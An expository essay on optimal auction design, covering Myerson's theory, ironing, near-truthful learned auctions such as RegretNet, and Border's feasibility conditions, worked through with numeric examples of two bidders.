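# Deterministic and anonymous optimal auctions: what Myerson's and Border's results require of learned mechanisms that are only nearly truthful

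## The selling problem and the terms it needs

Auction design studies how to sell something when the seller does not know what the buyers would pay. The seller sets the rules that determine, from the bids, who wins and who pays what. Bidders then act in their own interest, so rules that look profitable can earn little once bidders learn to understate what the item is worth to them. Myerson (1981) solved this problem for a single item in *Optimal Auction Design*. The problem has no general solution for several different items, and *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the exact optimum remains unknown even for two bidders and two items. Computer scientists therefore began training neural networks to act as auctions in the late 2010s. These auctions earn well, but they usually leave bidders a small incentive to lie, and classical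 theorems such as Myerson's assume there is none.

Myerson's model has one seller, one item and any number of bidders. Each bidder has a value, also called a type, which is the most that bidder would pay. The bidder knows this value, while everyone else knows only a probability distribution for it. The values are independent, meaning that one bidder's value gives no information about another's. They are also private, meaning that learning a rival's value would not change one's own. In Myerson's example of a painting, how much a bidder enjoys looking at it is a private matter. The model leaves out uncertainty about whether the painting is an old master or a copy, which would give a bidder good reason to reconsider after hearing that a well-informed rival put a very low value on it. The model also assumes that bidders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain in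 money.

A seller could use any game, including one with rounds, signals and entry fees, but Myerson's revelation principle shows that the seller loses nothing by considering only auctions in which bidders report their values and cannot gain by lying. Given any auction and a set of strategies that no bidder can gain by changing, the seller can build a new auction in which each bidder reports a value. The seller works out what each bidder would have done in the old auction with that value, then applies the old rules to those actions. A bidder who could gain by lying in the new auction could also have gained by changing strategy in the old one, so no bidder can gain by lying.

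### A second-price auction with three values

Suppose two bidders each have a value of 4, 5 or 8 with equal probability. Textbooks usually let values vary continuously, but real bids are in whole cents. *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design* (Giannakopoulos and Hahn, 2024) rebuilds Myerson's theory for finite sets of values like this one.

The seller runs a second-price auction, the sealed-bid format Vickrey proposed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and a fair coin settles ties. If bidder 1 bids 8 and bidder 2 bids 5, bidder 1 gets the item for 5. When both bid honestly, the price is the lower of the two values, which is 4 in five of the nine equally likely pairs, 5 in three and 8 in one. The seller therefore earns 43/9 on average, or about 4.78.

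The ex-post allocation rule is the function that gives each bidder's chance of winning for every full list of bids. Write it $a_i(b)$, where $b$ is the list. At bids (8, 5) the chances are 1 and 0; at (5, 5) they are ½ and ½. A payment rule $p_i(b)$ does the same for money. A bidder with value $v_i$ then gains

$$u_i(v_i; b) = v_i\,a_i(b) - p_i(b).$$

A bidder does not see the full list when choosing a bid, though. What matters at that moment is the interim allocation rule, the chance of winning given only one's own value, averaged over the values of the others: $A_i(v_i) = \mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}[a_i(v_i, v_{-i})]$, where $v_{-i}$ stands for everybody else's values. A bidder with a 5 surely beats a 4, which turns up a third of the time, and wins the coin toss half the time against another 5. That makes 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The other entries follow in the same way:

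| Value | Interim chance of winning | Average payment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 13/6 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 5/6 | 13/3 | 7/3 |

The interim rule is much smaller than the ex-post rule. With ten bidders and three possible values each, the ex-post rule gives ten chances of winning for each of 59,049 lists of bids, while the interim rule has only thirty numbers. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, points out that the thirty interim chances and thirty matching average payments are enough to express both a bidder's incentive to be honest and the incentive to take part. However, some interim rules correspond to no auction. For instance, two bidders cannot both be certain of winning with a value of 8, since sometimes both have that value. Border's conditions, a set of inequalities, separate the possible interim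 rules from the impossible ones.

### Truthfulness, and falling short of it

An auction is individually rational if a truthful bidder never ends up worse off than by staying away. The second-price auction meets this condition because the winner pays at most the winning bid and the loser pays nothing. Myerson required only that a bidder not lose on average given his own value. Suppose the seller charged each bidder his average payment from the table up front, win or lose. The averages would not change, so the auction would still meet Myerson's condition, but a bidder with an 8 who lost the coin toss to another 8 would pay 13/3 and win nothing.

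The second-price auction is also dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), meaning that bidding truthfully is best whatever the others bid. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) describes every lottery-free, truthful and individually rational auction of one item as a set of take-it-or-leave-it offers. Each bidder faces a price that may depend on the other bids but never on his own. In the second-price auction, that price is the rival's bid. A bidder who values the item at 8 and faces a bid of 5 gains 3 by bidding truthfully. If he bid 4, he would lose the item and that gain, and no bid would lower the price. A bidder who values the item at 5 and faces a bid of 8 could bid 8 and force a coin toss, but if he won, he would pay 8 for something worth 5 to him.

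Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) requires only that telling the truth be best on average, when the others tell the truth. Every DSIC auction is BIC, but a small change to the example shows that not every BIC auction is DSIC. The winners stay the same, but the winner's payment now depends only on the winner's own bid: 4 for a bid of 4, 13/3 (about 4.33) for a bid of 5, and 5.20 for a bid of 8. These prices reproduce the average payments in the table exactly, so the seller still earns 43/9, and a bidder who knows only the odds still does best by being honest. This resembles a first-price auction, in which the winner pays his own bid, except that the auctioneer lowers the bid for him.

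Now suppose a bidder who values the item at 8 learns that the rival has bid 4. If she bids her true value, she wins and pays 5.20. If she bids 5 instead, she still wins but pays only 4.33, so she gains 13/15, or about 0.87, by lying.

That amount is the bidder's regret: the most a bidder could gain by a false bid, with the others' bids held fixed. In symbols,

$$\text{regret}_i(v) = \max_{s}\,\bigl[v_i\,a_i(s, v_{-i}) - p_i(s, v_{-i})\bigr] - \bigl[v_i\,a_i(v) - p_i(v)\bigr],$$

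where $s$ can be any bid open to bidder $i$.

An auction is ε-DSIC, or near-truthful, if no bidder can gain more than ε by lying, at any list of bids. Plain DSIC is the case ε = 0. *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* (Gonczarowski and Weinberg, 2018) uses the term this way. The altered auction is ε-DSIC only for ε of 13/15 or more. Its average regret is much lower, 13/135 or about 0.096, because a bidder can gain by lying in only one of the nine pairs of values.

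Average regret matters because people who train auctions usually report it. Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss*, distinguish it from approximate BIC and observe that, with finitely many values, an average regret of exactly zero amounts to DSIC. This equivalence doesn't hold above zero, since an average of 0.096 is compatible with a regret of 0.87 at one particular pair of values. They also doubt that bidders will pass up a gain just because it is small, since a bidder who meets the same auction repeatedly may find a lie that pays reliably. In the altered auction, a bidder with an 8 who faces the same low-value rival every day would soon learn to bid 5.

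### Lotteries and names

An auction is deterministic if every list of bids leads to one certain outcome. The second-price auction is random only when it breaks ties with a coin flip, so giving every tie to bidder 1 makes it deterministic. The auction is still truthful, because a truthful bidder who wins a tie pays exactly their value and gains nothing, and revenue stays at 43/9.

Replacing the coin with a rule that favours bidder 1 makes the auction deterministic but no longer anonymous. Tzamos and Wilkens (2014), in *The Value of Knowing Your Enemy*, call an auction anonymous if permuting the bids permutes the winning chances and the prices in the same way, so that bidders' names don't matter. The neural-network literature calls this permutation-equivariance. An auction can be both deterministic and anonymous if it withholds the item at ties. At bids of (5, 5), swapping the bidders changes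 nothing, so an anonymous rule must treat them identically, and since a deterministic rule cannot give the item to both, it must give it to neither. Ties come up a third of the time in the example, and if the winning prices stay the same, withholding the item at every tie cuts revenue from 43/9 to 26/9. Tzamos and Wilkens concede in a footnote that their definition is unsatisfactory for deterministic auctions for this reason. With continuous values, exact ties have probability zero and the problem mostly disappears.

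Anonymity is a property of the auction, and it is separate from whether the bidders draw their values from the same distribution. In the version that favours bidder 1, the bidders are identical but the rule is not anonymous, because with a value of 5, bidder 1 wins two times in three and bidder 2 only one time in three.

The opposite case arises if we return to the fair coin and bidder 2 has an 8 nine times in ten, and otherwise a 4 or a 5 with equal probability. The rule is as anonymous as before, but bidder 1 now wins with a 5 only 7.5% of the time, while bidder 2 with a 5 still wins half the time. Anonymous rules are common in practice even when bidders' distributions differ. *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing* (2015), for example, analyses a seller who posts one price for all such bidders, as in eBay's buy-it-now sales.

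Sellers have several reasons to want anonymity. Tzamos and Wilkens give the example of search advertising, where large advertisers can use their bargaining power to insist on equal treatment and small ones can copy their accounts to escape a bad deal. Sometimes the data contain no names, and *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information* (2026) derives symmetric auctions from that limitation alone. Sellers may also face legal constraints, and Deb and Pai (2017), in *Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions*, cite California's and Michigan's bans on preferential treatment by race, sex or ethnicity in government procurement. But they show that anonymous rules do little to guarantee fair outcomes. If bidders need not bid their true values, a seller who knows the distributions of those values can design an anonymous sealed-bid auction that favours almost whomever she likes. Some of these designs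 would make a bidder lose money after the fact, so they conflict with strict individual rationality.

### Learned auctions and what a buyer may want from one

A learned mechanism is a neural network that maps a list of bids to each bidder's chance of winning and payment. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known design, RegretNet. During training, the computer draws lists of values from the known distributions, feeds them to the network as honest bids, and adjusts the network to raise the average total payment, so it needs no examples of good auctions. It also searches for each bidder's most profitable lie and penalises the regret it finds, which pushes the network towards truthfulness. The measured regret never exceeds the true regret, as *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes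 explicit, and it can be much lower because the search can miss the best lie.

Single-item auctions are the natural test for such a network because the optimal auction is known. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites the recovery of Myerson-like reserve prices (minimum prices below which the seller keeps the item) in learned single-item auctions as key evidence for the method. But a platform or a public agency might have goals other than matching the optimal revenue.

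The seller may also want truthfulness, which spares bidders from guessing what their rivals will do. Vickrey counted this among the main advantages of the second-price auction. The seller may rule out lotteries, so that a loser can check the result from the bids alone without trusting a random draw, and may have to treat bidders alike. These requirements can conflict. Myerson's optimal auction ranks bidders by virtual value, which is the value minus a correction that depends on the bidder's own distribution, so it does not treat equal bids equally when the distributions differ. A network outputs winning probabilities, so it produces lotteries unless the designer prevents them, and it is normally only approximately truthful.

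Anyone building or buying a learned auction needs to know which combinations of high revenue, truthfulness, determinism and equal treatment are possible. They also need to know whether a combination that is possible in theory for exactly truthful auctions remains possible, at the same revenue, when bidders can gain a little by lying.

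## Computing the best possible single-item auction

A learned auction's revenue is hard to judge without knowing the most any auction could earn. For a single item, Myerson showed how to compute that maximum from the distributions of the bidders' values. He first showed that truthfulness fixes what bidders pay once the seller has chosen their chances of winning. The seller can then write average revenue in terms of those chances alone and pick the best winner separately for every list of bids.

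### Truthfulness fixes the payments

Take one bidder and hold the other bids fixed. Let $a(v)$ be the chance of winning with a bid of $v$, $p(v)$ the payment, and $u(v) = v\,a(v) - p(v)$ the gain from bidding honestly. A bidder with value $v$ who bids $s$ gets the same chance of winning and the same bill as an honest bidder with value $s$, but each win is worth $v - s$ more to him. The lie therefore brings him $u(s) + (v-s)\,a(s)$, and truthfulness requires

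$$u(v) \;\ge\; u(s) + (v-s)\,a(s) \quad\text{for every } v \text{ and } s.$$

The same inequality must hold with $v$ and $s$ swapped. For $s < v$, the two together give

$$(v-s)\,a(s) \;\le\; u(v)-u(s) \;\le\; (v-s)\,a(v).$$

Comparing the outer terms shows that $a(s) \le a(v)$, so a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning. Dividing by $v-s$ and letting $s$ approach $v$ shows that the gain $u$ grows at the rate $a(v)$. The gain at $v$ is then the gain at the lowest possible value, $\underline v$, plus the area under $a$ between the two. Since the payment is $v\,a(v) - u(v)$,

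$$p(v) = v\,a(v) - \int_{\underline v}^{v} a(s)\,ds - u(\underline v).$$

Conversely, suppose the chance of winning never falls as the bidder's value rises, and payments follow this formula. Then $u(v)-u(s)$ is the area under $a$ between $s$ and $v$, which is at least $(v-s)\,a(s)$, so a bidder with value $v$ cannot gain by reporting $s$. Individual rationality requires $u(\underline v)$ to be at least zero, and a revenue-maximizing seller sets it to zero.

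In a lottery-free auction, $a$ jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold $z$. By the formula, a winner then pays $v - (v - z) = z$, the lowest bid that would still have won.

Myerson worked with averages, replacing $a$ and $p$ with the interim chance of winning and the average payment. The formula then fixes only what a bidder with each value pays on average, so auctions with different rules can earn the same average revenue. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, a bidder with a value of 0.8 wins 80% of the time and pays 0.4 on average when he wins. In a first-price auction, he could bid 0.4, since Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, show that bidding half one's value is the best reply to a rival who does the same. If he bid 0.35 instead, his average gain would drop from 0.32 to 0.315. Both auctions sell to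 the bidder with the higher value and give no gain to a bidder with a value of 0, so they earn the same average revenue.

### From payments to virtual values

The integral in the payment formula is money the seller leaves with bidders. If she slightly raises the chance of winning for bidders with values near $s$, she can charge them more, by up to $s$ times the increase. But bidders with higher values could then do better by pretending to have a value near $s$, so she must leave more money with each of them.

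Let $F(v)$ be the probability that the bidder's value is at most $v$, and $f(v)$ its density. Bidders at $s$ have weight $f(s)$ and those above have weight $1-F(s)$, so the net benefit is proportional to $s f(s) - (1-F(s))$. Dividing by $f(s)$ gives the virtual value,

$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}.$$

A bidder's expected payment is the average of $\varphi(v)\,a(v)$, provided a bidder with the lowest value gains nothing. Brown University's lecture notes *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025) prove this by swapping the order of two integrals, and state that BIC is enough for the result.

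Summed over bidders, average revenue equals the average virtual value of the winner, counting zero when the item stays unsold. This formula doesn't include payments, so the seller only has to choose who, if anyone, gets the item. For each list of bids, she gives it to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeps it if every virtual value is negative. When the bidders' distributions differ, the winner may not be the bidder who values the item most.

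This rule is truthful only if a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning. This condition always holds in what Myerson called the regular case, where a bidder's virtual value rises with their value.

### Two bidders with uniform values

For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, $F(v) = v$ and $f(v) = 1$, so $\varphi(v) = 2v - 1$, which is regular and negative below 1/2. Both bidders have the same virtual value function, so the higher bidder wins if their bid is at least 1/2. The optimal auction is therefore a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2.

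Without a reserve, the seller earns the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. The winner's virtual value also averages 1/3, because the higher value averages 2/3 and $2 \times 2/3 - 1 = 1/3$.

With the reserve, both bidders fall short a quarter of the time and the seller keeps the item. Half the time exactly one bidder clears the reserve and pays 1/2. In the remaining quarter both clear it, and the lower value averages 2/3. Revenue is therefore

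$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac{5}{12} \approx 0.417.$$

On average, the reserve loses 1/24 in revenue from the sales it blocks and gains 1/8 from the higher price when just one bidder clears it. The best reserve stays the same as bidders are added, but it matters less because it blocks a sale with probability $(1/2)^n$ when there are $n$ bidders. Myerson points out that a seller who always sold to a lone bidder would earn nothing, because any positive bid would win. With a reserve of 1/2, she earns 1/4 on average.

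### When virtual values fall: ironing

Bulow and Roberts connected virtual values to the textbook theory of monopoly. When a seller faces one buyer, let $q$ be the probability of a sale and $v(q)$ the price that produces it. The seller earns $R(q) = q\,v(q)$ on average. The slope of this revenue curve at $q$, which economists call marginal revenue, is the virtual value of a buyer whose value is $v(q)$. For uniform values, $v(q) = 1-q$, so $R(q) = q(1-q)$ and its slope is $1-2q$, which again equals $2v-1$.

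If the revenue curve is concave, its slope falls as $q$ rises. Higher values correspond to smaller $q$, so virtual values rise with values and the case is regular. If the curve is not concave, virtual values fall as values rise over part of the range. Giving the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value would then sometimes favour a lower value over a higher one, and bidders would respond by understating their values.

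Ironing fixes this by replacing the sag with a straight line. The result is the lowest curve that lies on or above the revenue curve and never bends upwards, and its slope is the ironed virtual value. The slope is constant along the straight line, so all the values there get the same ironed virtual value. These values form a pooled interval, and the auction treats them alike.

Sellers can reach the straight line by using a lottery. In an example from Bulow and Roberts, a monopolist has 20 units to sell. She can sell exactly 20 at a price of 60, for revenue of 1,200. She can instead sell 15 units at 65 and raffle the other 5 among the next 15 buyers, charging each winner 55. The buyers with the highest values pay 65 to avoid the raffle. A buyer with a value of 70 gains 5 by paying 65, and would also gain 5 on average from a one-in-three chance to buy at 55. Revenue rises to 975 + 275 = 1,250.

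Ironing is also the best the seller can do in an auction. Brown University's *Non-regular Distributions & Ironing* (2025) gives a short proof. As long as a higher value never lowers the chance of winning, average virtual value is at most average ironed virtual value. The difference comes only from places where the straight line lies above the revenue curve and the chance of winning changes, so it is zero if the chance is constant across each pooled interval. *Algorithmic Pricing via Virtual Valuations* (2008) states that no truthful auction earns more than its average ironed virtual value, and that an auction that treats pooled values alike earns exactly that. It is therefore optimal to give the item to the bidder with the highest ironed virtual value, as long as that value is not negative.

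### The values 4, 5 and 8

The earlier example gave two bidders values of 4, 5 or 8 with equal probability. Now let the probabilities be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which makes ironing necessary. With finitely many values $v_1 < v_2 < \dots$, there is no density to divide by. Giannakopoulos and Hahn derive the virtual value for this case, in which the gap to the next value appears:

$$\varphi(v_k) = v_k - (v_{k+1}-v_k)\,\frac{1-F(v_k)}{f(v_k)}.$$

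Here $f(v_k)$ is the probability of the value $v_k$. A value of 4 becomes $4 - 1 \times \frac{1/2}{1/2} = 3$. A value of 5 has a larger correction because the next value is 3 higher, so it becomes $5 - 3 \times \frac{1/4}{1/4} = 2$. The highest value has no correction, so 8 stays at 8.

| Value | Probability | Chance that one buyer accepts this price | Revenue from one buyer | Virtual value | Ironed virtual value |
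|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8/3 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2.50 | 2 | 8/3 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The virtual value falls from 3 to 2 as the value rises from 4 to 5. A price of 5 sells half the time and earns 2.50 on average. Charging 8 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3 also sells half the time, but earns 8/3, or about 2.67. The point for a price of 5 on the revenue curve therefore lies below the straight line joining the points for prices of 8 and 4. Revenue along that line rises by 2 as the chance of sale rises by 3/4, so its slope is 8/3, which is the average of the virtual values 3 and 2 weighted by their probabilities.

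Myerson gives the ironed number a practical meaning. Suppose a seller faces a single buyer and values the item herself. Her best price is 4 if she values it at less than 8/3, and 8 if she values it at more than 8/3 but less than 8, while 5 is never the best price.

With two bidders, an 8 beats a 4 or a 5, and a 4 ties with a 5. At least one bidder has an 8 with probability 7/16. The seller's optimal revenue is therefore

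$$\tfrac{7}{16}\times 8 + \tfrac{9}{16}\times\tfrac83 = 3.5 + 1.5 = 5.$$

Giannakopoulos and Hahn show that this kind of auction is optimal even among BIC auctions that use lotteries, so 5 is the maximum for those as well.

To run the auction, the seller needs payments. The integral becomes a sum over the lower values:

$$p(v_k) = v_k\,a(v_k) - \sum_{l<k}(v_{l+1}-v_l)\,a(v_l).$$

If a fair coin settles ties, a bidder with an 8 who faces a low bid would have won half the time with a 4 and half the time with a 5. She pays $8 - 1\times\frac12 - 3\times\frac12 = 6$. The full list is short:

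| Own bid | Rival's bid | Chance of winning | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 or 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 or 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 1/2 | 4 |

The payments of 2 and 4 are averages over the coin toss. A low bidder who wins pays 4, a high bidder who beats another high bidder pays 8, and losers pay nothing, so no honest bidder loses money. The seller collects 4 when both bidders are low, 6 when exactly one is high, and 8 when both are high. These cases have probabilities 9/16, 6/16 and 1/16, so the expected revenue is again 5.

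A bidder with value 8 who faces a low bid gains 2 by bidding truthfully. If she bids 5 instead, she wins half the time and pays 2 on average, so she again gains 2. Giannakopoulos and Hahn prove that in any optimal DSIC auction with finitely many values, every bidder is exactly indifferent between bidding her true value and bidding the next lower one.

A second-price auction without a reserve earns only 4.4375 from the same two bidders. Adding a reserve lowers revenue further, to about 3.94 with a reserve of 5 and 3.50 with a reserve of 8. Most of the shortfall comes from payments that are lower than they need to be. If the seller keeps the winners of the second-price auction but charges them by the payment formula, she earns 4.875. For example, a bidder with value 8 facing one with value 5 pays 6.50 instead of 5.

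Pooling 4 and 5 adds the last 0.125. If a 5 beats a 4, a bidder with an 8 who faces a 4 could pretend to have a 5 and win for certain. To deter this lie, the seller can charge her no more than 4.50. With pooling, the lie wins only half the time, so the seller can charge 6. The seller loses a little elsewhere, because a bidder with a 5 no longer pays extra to beat a 4, but rivals with a 4 are common enough that the gain outweighs the loss.

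Breaking ties with a coin flip adds no revenue, because tied bidders have the same ironed virtual value. Bulow and Roberts note that the seller could instead always favour the tied bidder whose name comes first in the alphabet.

With the original equal probabilities, the virtual values are 2, 2 and 8. The values 4 and 5 already have the same virtual value, so no ironing is needed and the same auction is optimal. It earns 16/3, or about 5.33, compared with 4.78 for the second-price auction.

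### Computing the ceiling for other distributions

Each bidder's ironed virtual values depend only on that bidder's distribution, so the seller does not have to work through every possible list of bids in advance. Elkind showed in *Designing And Learning Optimal Finite Support Auctions* that the time needed to construct the auction grows only polynomially with the number of bidders and possible values. *Efficient Empirical Revenue Maximization in Single-Parameter Auction Environments* (2016) restates the method as an algorithm that takes one bidder's distribution at a time.

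When bidders have only finitely many possible values, their chances of winning no longer determine the payments uniquely, as Skreta (2007) notes in *Optimal Auctions with General Distributions*. In the pooled auction, the seller could charge a bidder with value 8 who faces a low bid anything from 4.50 to 6 without giving anyone a reason to lie. If the charge were below 4.50, a bidder with value 5 would start to bid 8. If all values between 5 and 8 were possible, the incentives of bidders with those values would narrow this range to a single payment. A truthful auction can therefore choose exactly the right winners and still earn less than the maximum, so comparing a trained network with the optimum requires checking its payments as well as its winners.

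A more serious error can occur when a distribution is mostly smooth but has one value that occurs with positive probability. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025) describes a seller who has a machine-learning prediction of a buyer's value. The prediction is exactly right with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Otherwise it is uninformative, and the value is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the prediction is $1/2-\varepsilon$. The standard formula doesn't account for the concentration at that point and gives a price of 1/2, just above what the buyer will almost certainly pay. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, that price earns at most 0.01, while charging the predicted value earns at least 0.485.

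Skreta's worked example contains a similar error. One bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1. The other's is 1/6 with probability 1/3, and otherwise uniform between 1/3 and 1. Skreta represents the concentration at 1/6 as an infinite density, so the correction disappears and the virtual value there is 1/6. After ironing, this bidder's virtual value is never below 0.054, and Skreta concludes that the seller should never keep the item. But there are no values between 1/6 and 1/3, and the discrete formula, which accounts for that gap, gives a virtual value of $\frac16 - \frac16\times\frac{2/3}{1/3} = -\frac16$.

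Comparing revenues confirms the error. Skreta's rule earns about 0.37. A second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 earns 5/12, or about 0.417, because both bidders' distributions match the uniform distribution above 1/2.

Drawing the revenue curve avoids both mistakes. *Strong Revenue (Non-)Monotonicity of Single-parameter Auctions* (2022) represents a concentrated value as an interval of sale probabilities and takes the virtual value from the slope of the curve. Without a neat formula, one can do much the same numerically by listing the possible prices, computing the chance of sale and the revenue at each, and drawing straight lines across any sags in the curve.

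### Where the argument needs its assumptions

A seller who gets the distributions of bidders' values wrong loses revenue, but the auction stays truthful. Myerson points out that the densities do not appear in the payment formula, so bidders still have no reason to lie. Three other assumptions matter more: bidders' values are independent, each value is a single number, and the auction is exactly truthful. A learned auction may violate any of them.

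The argument requires independent values once it uses averages, because it then assumes that a bidder who pretends to have a value of $s$ faces the same odds as a bidder who really has that value. If values are correlated, a bidder's own value is evidence about the rivals' values, so the two bidders face different odds. Myerson gives an example in which the seller uses this difference to take the bidders' entire gain. The payment formula still holds under correlation when the rivals' bids are held fixed, but the virtual values lose their simple form because the relevant distribution for each bidder changes with the other bids.

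The derivation also orders all possible bidders from the lowest value to the highest. For finitely many values, Giannakopoulos and Hahn use a theorem that an auction is truthful if no bidder gains by reporting the next value up or down. When a bidder has separate values for two items, there is no single next value to check.

*A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (Cai, Devanur and Weinberg, 2018) summarizes what changes when the seller has several items. With one buyer and two items, the best auction may need to offer infinitely many lotteries, and its revenue can fall when the buyer's values rise. With several bidders, the best BIC auction need not be DSIC. Virtual values still exist in the paper's more general theory, but the seller can no longer compute them from one short formula.

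Adding up the single-item ceilings gives the correct ceiling for several items only when selling the items separately is optimal. *Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values* (Mikami, 2026) shows when this holds for two or more bidders with identical distributions, independent values for each item, and no extra value for owning items together. When at least two items have a positive possible value below their highest one, separate selling is optimal only if the best way to sell to a single buyer is to offer each item only at its highest possible value.

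Two copies of the running example fail this test. A single buyer would bring in 4 if each item cost 8, but 8 if each item cost 4. Running the optimal auction twice earns 10, so some truthful auction must earn more than 10. In Mikami's proof, the extra revenue comes from ties. When both bidders have low values for the first item, the seller can use their bids for the second item to help decide who gets the first, which lets her leave less money with bidders who have high values. For a network that sells several items, the sum of the single-item optima is therefore only a lower bound on the maximum revenue.

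The derivation uses exact truthfulness in its first inequality. If a bidder may gain up to $\varepsilon$ by lying, the right-hand side of that inequality falls by $\varepsilon$, and every later step holds only approximately. In the running example, the seller could charge 6.10 instead of 6 to a bidder with value 8 whose rival bids low. That bidder would then gain 0.10 by bidding low. If bidders told the truth anyway, the seller would earn 5.0375, more than the maximum for a truthful auction.

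## Testing whether winning probabilities can be carried out

A seller can appear to earn more than Myerson's maximum by overcharging bidders or by promising more wins than there are items. In the running example, where two bidders have values of 4, 5 or 8 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, suppose the seller promises a certain win to a bidder with an 8 and a one-in-three chance of winning to a bidder with a 4 or a 5. Bidders with higher values never win less often than those with lower ones, and the promises add up to exactly one sale per auction on average. With payments from Myerson's formula, no bidder could gain by lying, and the seller would earn 16/3 (about 5.33), although the maximum is 5. But the seller can't always keep these promises, because both bidders have an 8 one time in sixteen and there is only one item.

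An interim rule is feasible if some ex-post rule produces it. Maskin and Riley needed a test of feasibility for their 1984 study of risk-averse bidders. Matthews conjectured one that same year, and Border proved it correct in 1991.

### Border's conditions

For each bidder $i$, pick any set $S_i$ of that bidder's possible values. Let $f_i(v)$ be the probability of the value $v$, and $A_i(v)$ the interim chance of winning with it. Border's conditions require, for every choice of sets,

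$$\sum_i \sum_{v\in S_i} f_i(v)\,A_i(v) \;\le\; 1-\prod_i\Bigl(1-\sum_{v\in S_i} f_i(v)\Bigr).$$

The left side is the chance that the winner has a picked value. The right side is the chance that at least one bidder has one. Whenever the winner has a picked value, at least one bidder does, so no auction can break the inequality. If we pick 8 for both bidders in the opening example, the seller has promised that the winner will have an 8 half the time, but at least one bidder has an 8 only 7/16 of the time.

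A set of winning probabilities can be impossible to carry out even if it has the seller handing out at most one item on average. In an example from Roughgarden, two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2 with equal probability. Bidder 1 must win 1/4 of the time with a 1 and 7/8 of the time with a 2. Bidder 2 must win 1/8 of the time with a 1 and 3/4 of the time with a 2. The seller would then sell exactly one item on average. But even if a 2 always beat a 1, bidder 1 would have to win at least 3/4 of the auctions in which both have a 2, and bidder 2 at least half of them, which is impossible with only one item.

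### Why no other condition is needed

Border's theorem also establishes, more surprisingly, that any rule meeting these inequalities is feasible. Roughgarden proves this by modeling probability as flow through a network from a source to a sink.

The source feeds one pipe for each list of values, and the pipe's capacity is the probability of that list. From each list, pipes of unlimited capacity lead to the possible results, which are that some bidder $i$ wins with the value $v$ he has in that list, or that the item stays unsold. Each result "bidder $i$ wins with value $v$" drains through a pipe of capacity $f_i(v)A_i(v)$, the promised probability of that result. The "unsold" result drains through a pipe whose capacity is the remaining probability. If a full unit of fluid can get through, the way it divides at each list is an ex-post rule that gives every result its promised probability.

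The max-flow/min-cut theorem states that the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of pipes whose removal separates the source from the drain. So it is enough to show that every such set has a total capacity of at least 1.

Suppose a cut removes none of the unlimited pipes. If it disconnects every list from the source, it has removed every pipe out of the source, and these have a total capacity of 1. Otherwise, we pick the values that appear in none of the lists still connected to the source. The cut must have removed the source pipe of every list containing a picked value, and together these pipes have the capacity on the right side of Border's condition. Every other value appears in some connected list, so fluid can still reach it, and the cut must remove its drain as well as the "unsold" drain. These drains have a total capacity of 1 minus the left side. The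 cut's capacity is therefore at least 1 plus the right side minus the left side, which is at least 1 whenever Border's condition holds.

### The test for identical bidders

When $n$ bidders share one distribution and one interim rule, it is enough to pick the same set $S$ for all of them. If $P(S)$ is the probability that a bidder's value lies in $S$, the condition becomes

$$n\sum_{v\in S} f(v)\,A(v) \;\le\; 1-\bigl(1-P(S)\bigr)^n.$$

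It is also enough to check level sets, which contain every value whose chance of winning reaches some cut-off. As a set grows, each further bit of probability adds less to the right side, because a bidder with a newly added value more often faces a rival whose value is already in the set. So if adding a value with a low chance of winning increases a violation, adding one with a higher chance cannot reduce it. The worst violation, if there is one, therefore occurs at a level set.

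That leaves one inequality for each possible value. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011), in *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design*, point out that a computer can run the whole test in little more time than it takes to sort the values by their chances of winning.

Myerson's optimal rule for the running example gives a bidder with a 4, a 5 or an 8 a chance of 3/8, 3/8 or 7/8. Compare it with a rule that a network might plausibly produce, with chances of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.85:

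| Picked values | Chance that some bidder has one | Winner has one: optimal rule | Winner has one: (0.20, 0.70, 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.425 |
| 5 or 8 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.775 |
| 4, 5 or 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

The optimal rule reaches the limit in the top row, because an 8 always beats a lower value, and in the bottom row, because the seller always sells. It falls short by 0.125 in the middle row, because one bidder has a 5 and the other a 4 in a quarter of auctions, and the 4 wins half of those on a coin toss. When the item always sells, a gap in a middle row indicates pooling. An auction that always sold to the bidder with the highest value would give values of 4, 5 and 8 winning chances of 1/4, 5/8 and 7/8, and would reach all three limits.

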